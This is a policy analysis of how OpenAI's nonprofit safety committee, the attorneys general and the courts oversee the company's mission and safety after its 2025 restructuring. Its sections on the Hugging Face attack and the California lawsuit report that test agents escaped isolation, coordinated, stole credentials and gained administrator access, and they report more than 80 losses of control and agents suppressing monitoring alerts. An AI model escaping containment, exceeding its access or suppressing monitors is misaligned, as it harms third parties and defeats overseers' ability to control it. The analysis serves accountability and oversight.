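Before October 2025, the committee had its authority because the nonprofit's board had granted it, and the board could presumably have withdrawn it without telling anyone. OpenAI has now promised two states that it will keep the committee. The nonprofit must notify California before it materially changes the committee's authority, and OpenAI cannot end its memorandum with California without the state's written consent.

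California is entitled to notice of these changes, but not to a veto. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for them, although it requires 21 days' notice of a change to the PBC's mission. OpenAI must also "promptly" give California any material amendment to the contract on the committee's approval right, which could mean after signing the amendment.

| Period | Who could halt a release | On what grounds | How the nonprofit could lose the power |
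|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to September 2024 | The nonprofit's board | Any | A change in the agreement that made it manager |
| September 2024 to October 2025 | The nonprofit's board, or its committee | Any for the board; safety and security for the committee | The same for the board; a board vote for the committee |
| Since October 2025 | The nonprofit's committee, apart from the PBC's own board and executives | Safety and security | A vote of the nonprofit's board after notice to California, which could claim a breach of the memorandum |

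The committee has only part of the nonprofit board's former power. Its authority covers only "safety and security", and OpenAI has not published a definition of that phrase. Kolter reads it broadly. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune (2025), he said the committee was "not just talking about existential concerns", and the article gave the example of a chatbot so badly designed that it harms people's mental health. This supports counting psychological harm, but the interview doesn't bind the PBC.

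The reference to earlier practice may also limit the committee's approval right. If the committee reviewed only major launches in 2024 and 2025, the PBC could argue that the right doesn't cover training, testing or contracts. If the committee reviewed those too, the same wording would protect a much broader right. Outsiders can't tell what it reviewed because OpenAI hasn't published the 2024 consent or the later contract. Not For Private Gain has asked, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

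The committee is also less separate from the PBC than the rule about its chair suggests. It had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune. Only Kolter sat on the nonprofit's board alone then, so the other three must have sat on both boards. If nobody left, Paul Christiano's arrival in September 2026 would have made it three members on both boards and two on the nonprofit's alone. Members must ignore stockholders' interests when they act for the committee, but those who also sit on the PBC's board must consider those interests in its ordinary meetings.

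The memorandum also does not protect individual committee members. It named Kolter as chair at the time of the recapitalization without specifying the length of his term. The nonprofit's board, most of whose directors also serve the PBC, could presumably leave the committee's authority unchanged and replace a chair who halted too many releases. This would be hard to hide from the attorneys general, which provides some protection.

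### The delays Kolter described

Kolter testified in May 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that the committee's questions or requests for data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

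Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does more than approve what executives propose. OpenAI's records should be able to confirm a formal request for a delay. The informal delays may matter just as much, because a committee seldom needs to block a launch if its questions are answered beforehand.

But the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or why. The two requests could have kept dangerous systems from the public for months, or held up a launch for a week while staff finished a report. They may also date from before October 2025, in which case they show how the committee worked while the nonprofit still managed the business.

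The lack of pushback may mean that executives respect the committee, or that the committee has asked only for delays they could easily accept. A better test would be a long delay to a very profitable model that Altman wanted to release, but no such case is public. In November 2025, Not For Private Gain urged the attorneys general to require a written record of the committee's reasons at the time of each important decision. With those records, the attorneys general could tell which explanation was right.

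### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face. About 1,200 AI agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack. Drawing on reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published in August, Not For Private Gain wrote that the agents stole Hugging Face's credentials and copied some of its private code. The agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

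OpenAI had several warnings. In May, a team noticed that agents from separate tests were communicating on an improvised message board, but did not understand what this meant. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. Its software for checking the models' written reasoning was not running on these tests. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its own models were behind the attack, and by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public.

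*Not For Private Gain* could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes or whether the committee had any part in the decision to resume testing. One OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while".

Kolter's right to information might not have helped, because it covers what the PBC's directors receive. If staff decide a problem is too small for the PBC's board, Kolter may not hear of it either. The staff who advised in June against stopping the test may well have seen no reason to alert a director.

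The committee's best-known power, halting a release, was also of little use here because OpenAI had not released the models. The memorandum can be read either way on whether the committee could have stopped the tests. The committee oversees "model development", and testing a model that can break into computer networks is surely an action relating to safety and security, so the approval right should apply. But the only drastic measure named in the memorandum is halting a release. The unpublished contract may also let it halt training and testing, which would make the committee much more useful.

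More escapes have come to light since October. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November 2026 against the nonprofit and the PBC, alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also accuses OpenAI of ignoring or missing signs of escape in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and of failing to follow its internal policies.

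No court had tested these allegations when The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reported them. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and that the lawsuit singled it out for something every major AI lab had encountered. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already promised tighter controls on agents, more isolated test environments and more resources for intervening when models misbehave.

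If the figure of 80 is roughly right, it is better evidence of the committee's position than the attack is. Any overseer can miss one unprecedented event. Missing dozens of smaller ones would mean that the committee lacked the information to do its job, while knowing about them and letting the tests continue would raise doubts about its judgement. The number could also include many trivial cases, which a committee of directors would have no reason to see.

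In a framework for disclosing such incidents, published in September, OpenAI said it would favour openness "even when significance is uncertain". According to a Reuters report carried in Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026), OpenAI and other AI companies had often disclosed escapes weeks or months after they happened, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them.

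### The inquiry and the pauses

OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack. The company published a technical report and commissioned an independent one, which is more than it had to do. But a follow-up letter from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that OpenAI had not released the instructions and scoring incentives it gave the models, or said whether it had identified every unauthorized action they took. The committee may have received this information privately, but OpenAI has not said what the committee's oversight involves.

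It is also unclear who decided on the pauses that followed. OpenAI suspended some of Astra's training and evaluation in August, when the model was approaching the critical level for cyber capabilities, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. It stopped training its most advanced models in September. By early October it had also cancelled its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety problems found in testing, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.

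These expensive decisions count in OpenAI's favour, but they are much weaker evidence about the committee. Not For Private Gain describes the August pause as the company's own decision, and The News International describes the later decisions the same way. The committee could have ordered them, approved a proposal from executives or only heard about them afterwards.

If executives made the decisions themselves, the public was relying on their caution, which could change with new executives or a new funding round. An order from the committee would be better evidence that the nonprofit's power works, especially if executives had opposed it. OpenAI could show which happened with GPT-6.1 Astra by disclosing who recommended withholding the model and who made the final decision.

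### Part-time directors and a company of thousands

The committee's members are directors with other jobs. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain called it "unrealistic" to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees working on a rapidly changing technology. The group wanted the committee to have full-time staff and consulting experts, but ten months later the group had found no public evidence of any staff dedicated to this work. *OpenAI Report Card*, published in October 2026, concluded that the committee "technically exists on paper".

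That verdict is too harsh given Kolter's testimony, but the criticism about staff is sound. Anyone challenging a claim that a model is safe has to read the test results, notice what the testers left out and perhaps run further tests. A director who has only a few days a month for the work cannot do this for every model, let alone for every internal experiment.

The nonprofit has the means to staff the committee, so if the committee still has no staff, the nonprofit's board has chosen not to provide them. The nonprofit can call on the PBC's employees free of charge or hire its own. Ten researchers at $1 million a year each would cost $10 million, or 1% of what the nonprofit planned in March 2026 to spend within a year.

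As far as the public record shows, OpenAI has not answered this criticism directly, but two directors came close to answering it at the trial. Kolter testified that about 200 people at OpenAI work on safety, in teams that test models, build safeguards, train models to follow human values and investigate problems (Lopatto and Field, 2026). The committee can presumably ask all of them for information, so it does not need to repeat their work.

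However, these people work for the PBC, whose executives set their pay and can reorganize their teams. In May, Kolter listed the preparedness team, which applies the risk thresholds, among OpenAI's safety groups. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI dissolved that team shortly before the attack on Hugging Face. Other teams may have taken over some of its research, as Kolter said happened when OpenAI closed two other safety groups earlier. Even so, a committee that depends entirely on the PBC's staff can learn only what they find and feel free to report.

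When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, said the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", while the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain took this as a sign that OpenAI's leaders do not think of the nonprofit as an overseer. The remark may not show that, since Taylor was answering a question about research. Still, "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a nonprofit whose committee can overrule the PBC on safety.

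David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, left the company and criticised it in *The Atlantic* in October. He argued that OpenAI tends to fix safety problems only after they appear, and that AI labs lack the redundancy of nuclear plants and airports, where one mistake or broken part should not cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he also cited a recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right that OpenAI hurries from one launch to the next, a committee that reviews models just before release will see the problem too late to do much more than delay the launch.

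Christiano's appointment gives the committee a member who has spent years on these problems and takes them seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He described the committee's role as "overseeing risk management", which is broader than approving releases. He also wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", a standard that nobody outside OpenAI can yet apply to the committee.

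Outside researchers may supply some of the missing expertise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring. If these organisations can report freely to the committee, its members will no longer have to rely only on OpenAI's employees.

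The assessors' access is narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

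The nonprofit already has a stronger right to information than these assessors do, because its own board makes the final decision on how much access to the PBC's staff and research it reasonably needs. With a few full-time experts, the committee could use that right to learn of failed tests while testing is still under way.

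## What can attorneys general and the public check?

Under the 2019 structure, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could question almost any decision OpenAI's business made, because a charity managed the business. After the 2025 recapitalization, their power over charities reaches fewer of those decisions, but OpenAI has to tell them more. Members of the public generally can't enforce the mission in court under either structure.

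### How far the attorneys general can reach

California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of charities incorporated there. Neither supervises ordinary companies this way, but under the 2019 structure, supervising the nonprofit's directors meant supervising the business they managed. As Not For Private Gain told the two officials in May 2025, their authority extended as far as the nonprofit board's.

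If OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in 2024 in a way that was bad for the mission, only to raise investors' returns, an attorney general could have challenged the nonprofit's directors for allowing it. The PBC's directors now make such decisions, and they may lawfully weigh the mission against returns. To challenge a similar change today, an attorney general would have to argue that the nonprofit's directors breached their duty by leaving the PBC's directors in office, which would be much harder to prove.

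The attorneys general can do more about safety, because the nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could intervene if, for commercial reasons, the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model.

The weakness of the old arrangement was that OpenAI owed the attorneys general no special reports, so they had to find out about problems in other ways. Delaware Attorney General Jennings opened her 2024 review "in reaction to news" of the restructuring plan, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

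### What OpenAI has to tell them

OpenAI now has to warn California before its most important structural changes. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the nonprofit must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC
- a change to the PBC's mission
- an amendment that ends the nonprofit's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its Class N rights
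- a move of either headquarters out of California

The 21 days start only when the notice contains all the material facts. California gets no veto, but it would have time to go to court. Three weeks is short for a complicated transaction, since Jennings took more than a year to review the last one. The list also leaves out commercial contracts, so it did not require OpenAI to notify California before OpenAI and Microsoft dropped their AGI clause in April 2026.

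California can hire experts to review these transactions and charge the nonprofit for the reasonable cost. But this right covers only the four kinds of change on the list, so the memorandum does not make OpenAI pay if California wants an engineer to assess whether the safety committee is doing its job.

For routine supervision, members of the nonprofit board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet the California attorney general's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI must also provide "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission". The memorandum does not require anyone from the safety committee to attend the meetings, although some directors may sit on both committees. It also doesn't require either side to publish what they discuss, so the public cannot judge how demanding the meetings are.

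*Not For Private Gain* says both attorneys general are entitled to the meetings. Delaware's public summary mentions only advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

California also has reasons to want OpenAI to prosper. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in California attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. An attorney general who seriously restricted OpenAI could cost the state a lot of revenue. California still sued the company in November 2026, but the risk of losing revenue could affect how hard a future attorney general presses.

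### Enforcing the memorandum

San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the memorandum. The memorandum ends only if both parties agree in writing, so OpenAI cannot withdraw on its own. A later attorney general could still release OpenAI from the terms or choose not to enforce them.

The memorandum sets no penalty for breaking a promise. Its parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit, even though the PBC has to keep several of the promises. If the PBC broke one, California would probably have to sue the nonprofit and ask the court to order the nonprofit to use its power over the PBC's directors.

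California also agreed not to object only on the condition that OpenAI had left out no material facts. If it later found that OpenAI had hidden any, it could argue that it was free to object. A court would be reluctant to undo the restructuring now that investors have committed more than $100 billion on the new terms, so the condition is probably more useful in negotiation than in a lawsuit.

### The first annual report

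The public's main entitlement under the memorandum is a report that the PBC must publish "at least annually" to demonstrate its progress toward the mission. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report only to its stockholders, and only every two years, so OpenAI promised more than the legal minimum. But the memorandum does not set a date, list topics or require an outside check, so a report that described only successes might satisfy it.

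Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. There was no sign of one by mid-November, although OpenAI may have published it without attracting attention. Failing to publish by then would not clearly be a breach, because "annually" could mean by the end of 2026.

Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to cover eight topics. Without a report, the public has only the following information about them.

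| Topic | What is public |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as "safety and security" | No definition from OpenAI |
| How the safety committee has used its powers | Zico Kolter's testimony about two formal requests for delay |
| What staff and money the committee has | No figures |
| How the committee learned of safety incidents | Only that it is overseeing the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack |
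| How directors handle divided loyalties | A training requirement, but no account of actual conflicts |
| How OpenAI would stop competing with a rival and assist it | The promise in the Charter, but no plan for keeping it |
| Whether the nonprofit's powers would survive a stock-market listing | No confirmation from OpenAI |
| How the PBC decides which directors are independent | The general test in the memorandum, but not the board's reasoning |

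California's attorney general should already know more than the public about the first topic, because OpenAI must send the office the contract on the committee's powers. The office would also receive notice if a listing reduced the nonprofit's Class N rights. It can raise the other six topics at its meetings, an opportunity the public doesn't have.

The group also asked for specific numbers on the committee's resources so that outsiders could track them from year to year. This is a modest request, since disclosing the budget and the number of full-time staff would reveal no trade secrets.

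### The October 2026 Report Card

In the absence of an official account, critics published their own, *OpenAI Report Card*, in October 2026, a year after the California agreement. Its authors had written to Bonta in May that the board structure lacked "sufficient safeguards to preserve independent oversight". The report uses press reports, court exhibits and company announcements to compare OpenAI's conduct with the law and the memorandum, and gives a verdict on each subject.

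The Report Card is a useful guide to the evidence, but it sometimes grades OpenAI against promises the company did not make. The memorandum requires the PBC to supply what the nonprofit reasonably needs and sets no staffing standard for the safety committee, but the Report Card says it requires the nonprofit to staff and resource that committee properly. The Report Card also mistakes the missing word "safely" in a tax filing for a change to the mission itself.

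Critics argue that it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profits under this structure. If they are right, OpenAI could keep every promise in the memorandum and still fail its mission, and a check on compliance alone would miss that failure.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

After the attack on Hugging Face, California opened a formal investigation instead of relying on the memorandum's meetings. Attorney General Bonta announced the investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it looked forward to continuing to work with his office.

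In the lawsuit that followed on 16 November, the California Attorney General claims that OpenAI engaged in unfair competition, partly by making misleading statements about how safely it developed and tested models. The suit also claims that OpenAI's unsafe testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community. The complaint's title page cites only the laws on these two subjects, not charity law or the memorandum. California could have brought the same claims against a company with no charitable mission.

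The fines may be small. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 80 reported losses of control as one violation by both the nonprofit and the PBC, the total would be $400,000, or about five minutes of OpenAI's revenue. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people OpenAI misled. California also wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which would matter more to OpenAI than a small fine.

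The lawsuit raises doubts about how much California learns through the memorandum. Bonta alleges that the full extent of the violations is "unknown due to OpenAI's lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Yet his office had been entitled to quarterly meetings and timely information for a year. Either it did not ask the right questions, or OpenAI's answers were incomplete. OpenAI disputes the criticism.

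OpenAI provided the count of more than 80 losses of control, though Bonta's office may have obtained it through its subpoena rather than in an ordinary meeting. The complaint also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. If voluntary disclosures become evidence in lawsuits, AI companies may disclose less. Mandatory reporting would reduce that problem, because a company could not protect itself by staying silent.

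California can also penalize OpenAI under SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, for breaking its published safety framework. In May 2026 OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with that law. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework. For example, the Preparedness Framework applies to models used inside the company, while the new framework mostly covers models released to others. OpenAI's most serious known failure, the attack on Hugging Face, came from internal testing, where the framework backed by penalties may be weakest.

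Other officials are investigating or suing. The Report Card notes that ten state attorneys general asked the SEC to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI goes public, and that on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a coalition seeking answers about the Hugging Face attack, according to the office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. At least eight states had already sued over harm that they say ChatGPT caused its users, the Associated Press reports. These officials can protect consumers and investors, but most have no authority over OpenAI's charitable mission.

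### Musk v. Altman

The only trial about that mission so far came from a private lawsuit. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that he had intended the money for charitable purposes. He claimed that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, that Altman and Greg Brockman had enriched themselves at his expense, and that Microsoft had helped with the breach, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He wanted $150 billion in damages, Altman's removal and an end to the 2025 structure.

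After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. He sued in 2024 and said he had not understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation until 2023. OpenAI replied that he should have known much earlier. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict and dismissed the claims.

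The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its charitable promises. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The status of that appeal is unclear. *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (IBTimes Australia, 2026) describes a Ninth Circuit appeal, but in a separate trade secrets case brought by Musk's company xAI.

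A court may never decide the question. Even if Musk wins his appeal on timing, he would still have to prove his claims. The attorneys general would be the natural plaintiffs in a new case against the 2025 restructuring, but they agreed not to object to it.

Still, Musk's lawsuit gave the public more information than the memorandum had by then. The trial revealed Microsoft's profit caps, its original contract with OpenAI, Altman's outside investments and Kolter's account of the delays. OpenAI had not volunteered most of this, and no term of the memorandum clearly required it to. Lawsuits are an unreliable substitute for regular reporting, though, because someone must have the money and the legal right to sue, and the parties choose which documents to emphasise.

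### Who else can sue over the mission?

Charity law usually leaves enforcement to attorneys general because a charity can have very many beneficiaries. The mission of OpenAI's nonprofit is to benefit all of humanity, so if every beneficiary could sue, anyone could. People can still sue OpenAI for their own injuries, but not merely because it neglected the mission.

The PBC's directors likewise owe no duty to members of the public just because the company is supposed to benefit them. Stockholders can sue if the directors neglect their balancing duty, but while the company is private, those who sue must together own at least 2% of its shares. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, that is $25 billion of stock, so only the largest holders could sue alone.

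The nonprofit is one of the large stockholders that can sue to enforce the public benefit corporation's (PBC's) purpose, and an attorney general could press the nonprofit's directors to do so. They would have little reason to sue, since they can replace the PBC's directors instead. For other large stockholders, a successful suit would usually reduce their own returns. *Not For Private Gain* found no reported case by May 2025 in which anyone had enforced a Delaware PBC's purpose.

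A stock-market listing would make it much easier to bring such a case. Under Delaware law, stockholders of a listed public benefit corporation can bring one if they own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A foundation or a group of former employees could afford that, but they would still find it hard to win because courts defer to directors who made an informed and disinterested decision. Their best chance would be a case in which the directors never considered the mission or had a personal interest in the outcome.
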